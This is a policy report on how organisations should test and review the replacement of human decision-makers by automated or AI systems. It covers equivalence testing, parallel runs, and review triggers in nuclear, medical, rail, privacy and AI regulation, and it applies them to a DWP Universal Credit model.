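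*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He discloses that after the study he took an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. The most important limit is that people made every hiring decision, so a company that also lets the software choose whom to hire can't cite this experiment as support.

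### What detained defendants would have done

The firm could follow the people it hired, but it couldn't find out how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where American judges decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. The court learns whether a defendant would come to his hearing only if the judge releases him. A detained defendant has no chance to miss it, so nobody can check whether a model was right to rate him high-risk.

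Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. If a lenient judge released 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge released 80, the researchers could take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knew, and let an algorithm pick the ten riskiest for detention. They could then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80, without having to guess what the defendants detained by the lenient judge would have done.

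In broader simulations, which did require assumptions about detained defendants, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Comparing judges can test an algorithm that detains more people than a lenient judge does, but not one that would release people whom every judge detained. Other methods fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that they all depend on assumptions nobody can verify. The bail study is therefore good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the algorithm, partly because judges could still overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie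 and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so.

A welfare agency that investigates only the claims its software flags has a milder form of the same problem. Unlike a court, it can cheaply investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims.

### Running both processes on the same cases

An equivalence test needs a baseline, so the agency should measure the old process before dismantling it. For the earnings check, a specialist could take 1,000 recent decisions at random, obtain the payslips, and count how many debt notices were wrong and how many of those the agency caught in time. This also shows whether the old process is good enough to use as the standard. If officers were wrong in 20% of cases, it isn't enough to show that a program is no worse.

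The agency can then run the new system in parallel. The software processes real claims as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Officers decide every claim as usual without seeing that output, so each claim gets two answers.

Suppose the agency does this for 2,000 claims, and the officers and the software agree on 1,900. The specialist investigates the other 100 without knowing which answer came from whom. She finds that the software was wrong in 55 and the officers in 45, so the software made ten more mistakes, a difference of 0.5% of all claims. She should also check a random sample of the 1,900, because the officers and the software can make the same mistake.

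The specialist should read the 55 mistakes one by one, and the agency should publish its results separately for groups such as people with irregular hours. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service's matching system, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. The system treated groups equally overall, but the audit found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one group.

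Amsterdam did much of this well with Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, before comparing the model with its caseworkers, the city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. After the city corrected the model, the model's Algorithm Register entry listed "equivalence" as an advantage, meaning that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

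The live pilot cast doubt on that finding, and the model also flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off for flagging someone was too low, because staff had labelled more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the new pattern of bias harder to explain. The city also could not compare the pilot with its caseworkers' screening, because the model had replaced it. Leaving a random tenth of applications with the caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

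### Why "no significant difference" proves little

In the example with 2,000 claims, the software's error rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than the officers'. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to +1.5 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two processes are equivalent. The data are also consistent with an error rate 1.5 points higher, which would mean 1,500 extra wrong decisions in 100,000 cases.

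In Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment, applicants accepted 93.6% of job offers after a human interview and 92.1% after an AI interview. These data are compatible with equal true rates, but also with a drop of about three percentage points.

A small test will usually find no significant difference, so an organisation that wants this result can get it by testing less. Careless testing has a similar effect. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. If the specialist skims the files and accepts both answers, the officers and the software will look equally good. Planting known errors, as airports do with their X-ray screeners, would reveal the skimming.

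An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the new system. The organisation first chooses a margin, the largest drop in performance it would accept, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is better than that limit. If the agency allows an increase of one percentage point in the error rate, its software fails, because the interval extends to an increase of 1.5 points. The European Medicines Agency calls this a non-inferiority comparison and reserves "equivalence" for tests that limit the difference in both directions.

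Now suppose the agency tests 10,000 claims and the results have the same proportions. The interval narrows to between 0.06 and 0.94 points, and the software passes. It is also significantly worse than the officers, because the interval no longer includes zero. Both results can hold because the software makes more mistakes, but the increase is smaller than the agency had said it would accept.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give a good recent example from medicine in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the readers find cancers. The main measure was interval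 cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening).

The trial's protocol set a margin of 20%. The rate of missed cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20, the highest ratio the margin allowed. The difference was not significant (p = 0.41), but that isn't why it passed. If the trial had been a tenth of the size and found the same ratio, the interval would have run from roughly 0.34 to 2.3. The difference would still not have been significant, but the researchers could not have ruled out that AI-supported screening missed twice as many cancers.

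The result also shows why the margin has to be set before anyone sees the data. The same system would have failed with a margin of 15%, so anyone who chose the margin afterward could have chosen the verdict. No formula gives the right margin. At the Swedish rates, a 20% margin means tolerating up to about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, in return for less work for radiologists and possibly better detection. An agency should likewise convert its margin into a number of people, using the number of cases it expects after the replacement. One percentage point was 20 people in the 2,000 test claims, but it is 1,000 people once the software handles 100,000 claims. The agency may also want a separate, stricter margin for claimants who could lose their rent money.

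### How many cases without a mistake are enough

Vendors sometimes offer simpler evidence, such as 300 test cases without a single error. This doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 independent cases right would be:

**0.99 × 0.99 × … (300 times) = 0.049, or about 5%**

With any higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. The vendor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%, and can't claim anything better. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications:

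**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of cases without an error**

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible rate | Errors this allows in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

A small office that handles 300 cases a year might accept the top row, because 1% would mean about three errors a year. An agency that processes a million cases can't, since its software could make 10,000 mistakes and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 47,000 cases.

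The shortcut also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the software will handle. If all 300 test cases come from three employers that each report pay in a uniform way, the agency learns little more than it would from three cases. The error rate is also less certain for small groups. If one claimant in ten has irregular hours, 300 cases include only about 30 such people, and a perfect score on their cases is compatible with an error rate of about 10% for that group.

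Many agencies can't afford to check 30,000 cases by hand. They could use the software on fewer cases, or keep checks that catch mistakes before they do harm. They should not report the clean run as proof that mistakes are rare.

### What a parallel run can't show

Because a parallel run affects nobody, it can't show how people will behave once the system's decisions count. Claimants who learn that a program ignores explanatory letters may stop sending them. Applicants may rewrite their CVs to suit the software, or decide not to apply. In the interview experiment, 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI agent, and on average they did worse in the language and analytical tests than those who picked a recruiter. The firm could not have discovered this by only running its agent over recordings of human interviews, nor would it have found that some applicants refuse to talk to an AI.

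Staff change their behaviour too. During a parallel run, officers still make all their usual enquiries. After the switch, an officer who reviews the software's output may trust it too readily (automation bias), and the agency would then be relying on a combination nobody tested, the software plus a less attentive officer. The appeals office may also struggle with more cases than it has ever had.

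Other effects take years to appear. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that good output from an AI system can hide the loss of the skilled people an organisation needs when something goes wrong. The paper offers no new data, and its evidence comes mostly from software development. But Arkansas had a related problem when a court blocked its care formula and the state could not readily return to its nurses' judgement. A parallel run can't reveal this kind of loss, because the old staff are still at work while it takes place.

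The best way to find the more immediate effects is to follow the parallel run with a live trial on a random share of cases, as Jabarian and Henkel did, while the old process continues for the rest. The agency can then compare withdrawals, complaints, appeals and delays as well as errors. It should start with decisions it can reverse, because mistakes in a live trial affect real people.

Even a live trial tests only one version of a system. If the supplier replaces the language model behind a voice agent that conducts interviews, the firm that bought it will have good evidence only about the previous version.

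## How existing law and safety rules decide which changes need review

Changes other than a supplier's update can also make an organisation's evidence out of date. Testing the whole process again after every change would cost too much, so regulators write review triggers, which are stated conditions that require a new assessment or approval when met. The nuclear, medical and railway industries have used such triggers for decades because they constantly replace old equipment with new equipment that does the same job. Most rules on personal data and AI are newer and often compare different things.

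### Digital controls in a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant operates under a licence based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Engineers replace parts and rewrite procedures all year. Since 1962, according to the Federal Register (1999), a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 has let companies make certain changes without the regulator's approval. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated in 2015 that each reactor went through about 475 brief screenings a year, about five of which led to a full evaluation.

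Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change includes anything that affects the "method of performing or controlling the function". A new controller can therefore count as a change even if it does the same job as the old one. The definition also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times set out in the plant's safety report, so giving an operator's task to a machine can count as a change.

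The company then checks the change against eight criteria, using the safety report as the baseline. Four ask whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two ask whether it could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any in the report. The last two cover limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material and the calculation methods behind the report. If the change meets any of the eight, the company needs a licence amendment from the NRC before making it.

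The criterion about different results is especially important when a plant replaces analogue controls with digital ones. Suppose two backup pumps each have an analogue controller that fails to start its pump once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. The plant then installs two identical digital controllers that each fail once in 10,000 attempts, but half of those failures come from a software fault that stops both at once. Both pumps now fail together about once in 20,000 attempts, which is 50 times as often as before, even though each controller fails a tenth as often.

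If the safety report considered the loss of one pump but never the loss of both, the new controllers could cause a malfunction with a different result, so the company must go to the NRC even though each controller is more reliable than the one it replaced. If the report already covered the loss of both, the company would have to rely on the other criteria to catch the problem. The current test focuses on what a malfunction does to the plant. Before 1999, the test was whether the change might create a malfunction "of a different type". Almost any digital replacement could have required review under that test, because a software fault is arguably a different type of malfunction from a worn relay.

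A welfare agency could use the same criterion. An officer's mistake produces one wrong debt, but a software fault can produce enough wrong debts in a week to overwhelm the appeals office.

The rule has weaknesses. The company judges its own changes, although it must keep a written evaluation of each and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. An unwritten habit of checking something by hand doesn't appear in the safety report, so the rule doesn't require anyone to notice when it disappears. The company also updates the report to include each change, so the next change is judged against the updated version. If the company treats a 5% rise in the likelihood of a malfunction as minimal, fifteen such rises in a row would more than double the likelihood, even though each would pass that criterion.

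### New technology in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer must name a device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and show that its own device is substantially equivalent. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the two to have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

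A new steel blade raises the same questions as an old one, such as how sharp and sterile it is. A surgical laser can burn tissue next to the cut, and evidence about blades doesn't show how often that happens.

This test suits AI because it concerns the kind of evidence a replacement needs as well as the size of the risk. An agency that replaces its officers with a language model keeps the intended use, which is to find overpayments. But it now has to find out whether rewording the instructions changes the model's answer and whether the model makes the same mistake about everyone in a certain kind of job, and it can't learn either from even a complete record of the officers' accuracy.

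The equivalence test requires a predicate that is itself a device, so software that takes over a doctor's judgement may not have one. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. No machine had done this before, so the manufacturer couldn't rely on equivalence and instead went through the FDA's De Novo review for new kinds of device. IDx-DR reached the American market in 2018.

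Once the FDA has authorised such a device, however, a later manufacturer can use it as the predicate for a new device, which can then become the predicate for another. The newest device may differ greatly from the original even if each one differs only slightly from its predicate. Bankston and Soltani's rule about the cost of surveillance had the same weakness.

After the FDA clears a medical device, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change to it needs a new submission. A change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also had the power to approve planned changes in advance, which lets a manufacturer retrain a model within stated limits without applying each time.

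### Six criteria for railways

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which European railway companies follow, deals directly with the build-up of small changes. It applies to technical, operational and organisational changes. Unless national rules define a significant change, the company first considers whether its change affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgement on six criteria to decide whether the change is significant. The right-hand column below applies these criteria to the earnings check.

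| Criterion | What the company considers | In the earnings check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The worst credible result, given any safety barriers outside the system | Thousands of wrong debts go out before anyone notices |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the company | The agency has never used a language model |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | The software, the data and the letters all change together |
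| Monitoring | Whether the company will be unable to watch the change and step in | Nobody examines the cases of people who don't reply |
| Reversibility | Whether the company will be unable to go back | The experienced officers have left |
| Accumulated changes | Recent safety-related changes that the company had judged insignificant | Last year the agency stopped writing to employers |

The last row corrects the weakness in the other two rules by requiring a company that automates one step a year to add up the steps, even if it was right to treat each as minor. The novelty criterion is also stricter than it looks, because a system that is routine elsewhere can still be new to the company installing it. Under the reversibility criterion, Arkansas officials would have had to consider what would happen if a court blocked the care formula, as one did.

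If the change is significant, the company must follow a set process to manage the risks, and an assessment body must independently examine how it did so. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by, for example, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use. But an assessment of one system applies in another setting only if the company shows that it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A benefits agency could apply this rule to a vendor's test results from another country.

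The criteria have no weights or thresholds, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a change is significant. The assessment body can be part of the company if it is independent enough, and the company may reject the body's conclusions if it justifies this in writing. Because the rule defines risk by the frequency and severity of accidents, a change that left the number of accidents the same but moved them to different people could go unnoticed.

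### When a privacy assessment goes out of date

Rules on personal data, unlike these engineering rules, cover what an organisation learns about people. Their main tool is the impact assessment, a documented review of how a system may affect people, made before or during its use.

In *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (memorandum M-03-22), White House budget director Bolten (2003) told US federal agencies to carry out or update a privacy impact assessment when a change to a system creates new privacy risks. The first of his nine examples is converting paper records to electronic ones. Holding the same records as before therefore doesn't exempt an agency that moves its files onto a computer.

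Four of the other examples concern the data: turning anonymous information into identifiable information, merging or matching databases, building purchased or public databases into a system, and adding information that raises the privacy risk, such as health details. The remaining four are new technology that significantly changes how a system manages information, log-ins for members of the public, significant new exchanges between agencies, and business process changes that put information to significant new uses.

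The list covers new data and new uses well, but new conclusions drawn from existing data less well. An official could reasonably call a fraud score calculated from existing fields a significant new use of the information, but a less careful official could call it a minor change, and the guidance exempts minor changes that create no new privacy risk.

Bolten also required an assessment when an agency systematically builds a commercial database into its own system, but not when an officer occasionally looks somebody up in one. He didn't say how many searches count as systematic. He required a reviewing official, other than the person who bought the system or carried out the assessment, to approve each assessment.

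Article 35 of the GDPR has a broader trigger. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing, particularly with new technologies, that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. It must judge that risk by considering the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Some cases always require an assessment, including large-scale monitoring of public places and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Article 35(11) also requires the organisation, where necessary, to review whether its processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. Police forces follow a parallel directive.

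In principle, this covers nearly everything in the earlier sections. Going from 2,000 cases to 100,000 changes the scope of the processing, and dropping the telephone call changes the risk. But an organisation has to know that the risk has changed before the duty to review arises, and the purpose of the review is to find that out. Managers who believe that automation hasn't changed the risk will see no reason to review it. A list such as Bolten's partly avoids this problem, because an official can see that two databases have merged without assessing the risk.

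### Government rules for automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology, including rule-based systems, that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. Robodebt, the Arkansas care formula and South Africa's bank check would all have met such a definition. Before a federal department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. One question is whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. The department must update its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

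The score puts each system on one of four levels. In the 2023 version of the directive, a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while software could decide alone at Levels I and II. If a department's safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A system with a raw score of 58% would then drop from Level III, which starts at 51%, to Level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. This is defensible if the safeguards work, but the questionnaire mostly records whether they exist, and a department can answer it without knowing how many mistakes they catch.

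Australia's revised policy on government use of AI took effect in December 2025. Agencies can begin with a short threshold assessment, which the Digital Transformation Agency describes in *Threshold assessment outcome*. If the assessing officer is satisfied that every risk is low, she may recommend skipping the full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, she must complete the full assessment, narrow the project until the risks are low, or abandon it. An approving officer then reviews her analysis and decides whether he agrees. Under the earlier pilot framework, described in *Internal review and next steps*, agencies also had to get legal advice on medium- and high-risk projects and were supposed to revisit that advice after significant changes.

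A short assessment saves work on harmless projects, but wrongly assuming that the task is unchanged does the most damage at this stage. The proposal that began Robodebt included a promise to ministers that income assessment would not change. An officer who believed that promise could have rated every risk low, and an approving officer who relied on the same paperwork might have agreed. In any case, Robodebt was rule-based, so it probably wouldn't have counted as AI.

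In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems that it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. Project teams describe the planned system and its setting, and in the Institute's version they also say whether it would replace an existing human or technical process that serves the same function. Teams then judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood, and repeat the exercise when the system or its setting changes.

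HUDERIA's question about the existing process is simple, and a team that answers it carefully has to describe that process while there are still people who can explain it. But HUDERIA is voluntary, and a description is enough to satisfy it. A team can write "caseworkers currently screen applications" without finding out which applicants the caseworkers wrongly flagged, which Amsterdam did find out.

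### What the EU AI Act compares

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use them. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, those that employers use to filter job applications, and several used by police. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Rule-based software is generally not AI under the Act, so most of the welfare systems in the earlier sections would probably fall outside it.

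Under the EU AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into use that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

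The definition comes from product safety law, and it makes sense. A provider with 500 customers can compare the technical records for each version of its system, but it can't know how each customer used to do the task. Planned updates don't count because otherwise a system that keeps learning might need a new assessment every night.

But the definition compares an AI system only with its own earlier version, not with the people who did the work before. Suppose a benefits agency buys a high-risk system to check 2,000 claims a year. In the second year it checks 100,000, and in the third it closes the telephone line that claimants used to correct mistakes. The harm could grow greatly, yet nobody has modified the software or given it a new purpose. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, so the provider could prevent this by writing volume limits into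 its instructions, but a company that charges for each claim has little reason to do so.

The agency's original decision to replace its officers gets some review, because the provider must carry out the conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. But that assessment measures the system against fixed requirements, so a system can pass even if it makes more mistakes than the officers did, or different ones.

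Article 27 partly fills this gap by requiring public bodies, and some private companies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how people will oversee it, and update the assessment when any of this changes. An agency that went from 2,000 claims to 100,000 would have to revise its description. A private employer that screens job applicants usually has no such duty, although Article 35 of the GDPR will often require it to carry out an impact assessment.

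A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, this happens when an organisation substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A manager could therefore turn an agency into a provider by giving a general-purpose chatbot a paragraph of instructions for deciding benefit claims. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must then hand over documentation and explain known faults, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose AI therefore have an incentive to include this prohibition in their terms.

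### Narrow tasks and profiling

Article 6(3) takes some systems out of the high-risk category even when people use them in a field such as hiring or welfare. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
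- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories, finding duplicate applications and improving the style of a finished text. According to the recital, these tasks are so limited that using AI for them in a high-risk field does not add to their risks. EU legislators have in effect written a version of the assumption into law for a small set of tasks. The assumption is reasonable for many of these tasks, since a full conformity assessment of a program that finds duplicate forms would have little benefit.

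The exemption works less well when a mistake in a small task affects a large decision. Suppose an employer uses a model to copy each applicant's work history from a CV into a table, which a recruiter uses to decide whom to interview. The model misses 1% of jobs on CVs in the local style and 15% on CVs from abroad, so foreign applicants appear to have career gaps. The recruiter still makes every decision, but she bases some of them on wrong information. A provider might honestly describe the copying as a narrow procedural task. A regulator could reply that a system with these errors materially influences decisions, but someone would first have to measure the errors.

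Recital 53 also lists linking data to other sources as a preparatory task. In the Dutch SyRI case, officials used linked files to pick out people to investigate.

The Act guards against that kind of use by keeping a system listed as high-risk in that category if it profiles people, whatever else it does. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as work performance, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A machine-learning model that gives claimants fraud scores or ranks applicants therefore can't use the exemption. This rule covers the most worrying new inferences, but not the CV table, because copying a list of jobs doesn't evaluate anyone.

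The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to make these decisions more uniform. A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in a public EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. But the 2026 amendments removed from the database entry the summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk. A rejected applicant can still find out which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it.

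### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. Rules for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, benefits and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

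The exemption for older systems matters more for replacements than the delay does. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. The amendments clarify that this exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. For example, if a vendor first sells a screening tool in November 2027, an employer could replace its recruiters with an unchanged copy in 2031 without the high-risk rules applying. The exemption depends on when the product first went on the market, even if it is new to the employer and its applicants. It has no end date for private employers, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

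The protection also gives vendors a reason not to change a design. A vendor that discovers its tool is unfair to older applicants may hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would make all the rules apply at once. Products that use general-purpose AI should benefit less from the protection, because their suppliers often replace the underlying models, and a replacement would presumably count as a significant change.

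The amendments' treatment of older systems could keep some hiring tools outside the high-risk rules for years, which is a real change for people affected when AI replaces a process. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nevertheless calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. She argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Companies that have to comply in 2027 may well agree.

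### The rules compared

Rules written for machines compare a system most carefully with what came before it, while rules written to protect people's rights tend to rate the new system's risk by itself. None of the data and AI rules discussed here requires an organisation to measure its staff's error rate before replacing them. Other laws sometimes force a review, as the equality duty did in *Bridges* and the duty to give public notice did in Arkansas, but in both cases someone had to sue first.

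In the last column, "rule" refers to the rule a process applies, "scale" to how often it runs, "checks" to the checks around it, "inferences" to the conclusions it produces, and "errors" to who is harmed by its mistakes. A law or safety rule misses a change if its wording gives no one a clear reason to look for that change, even if a careful assessor might look anyway.

| Rule | What it compares | What triggers review | Who decides | What it would miss |
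|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59 | The changed plant with its safety report | Any of eight criteria | The company, then the NRC if a criterion is met | Unwritten checks; inferences about people |
| US device clearance, 510(k) | A new device with an older device | A new device, or a change that could significantly affect safety, effectiveness or use | The manufacturer for later changes, the FDA for clearance | Scale; checks by staff around the device |
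| EU rail method | The railway system before and after a change | A significant change, judged on six criteria | The company, with an independent assessment if the change is significant | Inferences; errors that move to different people |
| US privacy guidance, M-03-22 | How an agency handled information before and after | A new privacy risk, with nine examples | The agency, with a separate reviewing official | Rule; errors; checks; scale, if the data and their use stay the same |
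| GDPR, Article 35 | Processing with the risks in its assessment | A likely high risk, or a change in risk | The organisation | Nothing on paper; any of the five if managers assume the risk is unchanged |
| Canada's directive | A system with a scored questionnaire | A new system, a scheduled review, or a change in functionality or scope | The department | Checks that disappear outside the system; scale, if nobody treats it as scope |
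| Australia's threshold assessment | A project with a scale of risk | Any risk rated medium or higher | An assessing officer and an approving officer | Any change the officers rate low; most rule-based automation |
| HUDERIA | A planned system with people's rights and the process it replaces | A new project, or a change in the system or its setting | The project team, voluntarily | Errors, if nobody measured the old process |
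| EU AI Act, substantial modification | An AI system with its earlier version | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider | The switch from people to AI; scale; checks |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A task with four low-risk conditions | Failing the conditions, or profiling | The provider | Errors in small tasks that feed large decisions; scale; checks |

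## A procedure for deciding when to review again

An organisation can combine the best parts of these rules into one procedure. It describes the baseline process, asks six questions about the replacement, then uses the answers to decide how much to review. It also sets conditions for reopening the decision later. The procedure draws on the rules and on the failures in welfare, policing and hiring, and no regulator uses it in this form.

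This procedure can be applied to a current case in Britain. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to help select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. DWP says its staff will make every decision, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

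### What the model would replace

DWP calls these checks Targeted Case Reviews. An agent asks the claimant for documents and works out whether DWP is paying too much or too little, or whether there may be fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*).

The baseline process for choosing claims was already partly automatic, because rules selected claims before an agent checked them. DWP's *Targeted Case Review* (2022), a paper for the board that ran Universal Credit, describes testing the reviews on random claims first and then on claims picked by risk rules, which looked for "higher risk behaviour" without pointing to a specific error. Officials planned to compare the two sets of claims "to find the most lucrative". Before starting a review, an agent previews the claim and can deselect it if it doesn't meet the selection criteria, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's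 *Social Security Benefits* (2024).

A useful description also needs numbers. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 24,180 reviews in 2022–23 and 923,630 in 2024–25, about 38 times as many. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, when DWP had expected 24%. At the 20% rate, agents found nothing wrong in about 740,000 of that year's reviews.

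DWP also checks a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, and 24% of those were incorrect. On this measure, the risk rules did worse than picking claims at random. DWP objects that the random check counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger sums. The objection is fair, but DWP could settle the matter by applying the same minimum error to both.

The informal parts of the process are harder to describe. An MP asked what proportion of cases staff had discontinued after checking them, and the minister gave no figure. An agent might drop a claim because she sees that the claimant has just left hospital, or she might never do so. DWP can find out by watching agents work and asking them about the claims they drop, but only before the model changes which claims they see.

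Hit rates also don't show how a review affects the claimant. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these reviews, and concluded that there were significant questions about whether the process could stay fair. So few interviews can't measure how common a problem is, but they can reveal problems that DWP doesn't count. In 2023, for example, DWP did not record how long it took to contact claimants under review, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* by the Child Poverty Action Group.

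### Six questions about the replacement

The middle column gives the main evidence or rule behind each question.

| Question | What it rests on | Answer for DWP's model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rule or prediction target changed? | The 52 programmers who coded one speed limit in very different ways | Yes, but the target is not public |
| Can it reach more people or run more often? | The American tracking cases, *Jones* and *Carpenter* | It can score more claims, but staff numbers limit reviews |
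| Does it use new data or draw new conclusions? | The SyRI judgment and the US list of privacy triggers | Not public |
| Are its errors distributed differently, or unknown? | Amsterdam's measurements of Smart Check and its caseworkers | Unknown |
| Has a check gone? | Robodebt | Unclear, because the preview may lose its purpose |
| Is it harder to contest? | The SyRI judges' objection to secret risk reports | Probably, if DWP doesn't explain why it chose a claim |

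The question about checks has the strongest evidence, because Robodebt's records show which enquiries the department dropped and what followed. Support for the question about contesting a decision comes more from legal reasoning than from measurement.

An organisation should treat "we don't know" as "yes" until it finds out, because otherwise it will have a reason not to look. DWP's secrecy makes this important. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department refuses to explain how it flags people for these reviews, and that it withholds or heavily redacts documents on data and equality protections.

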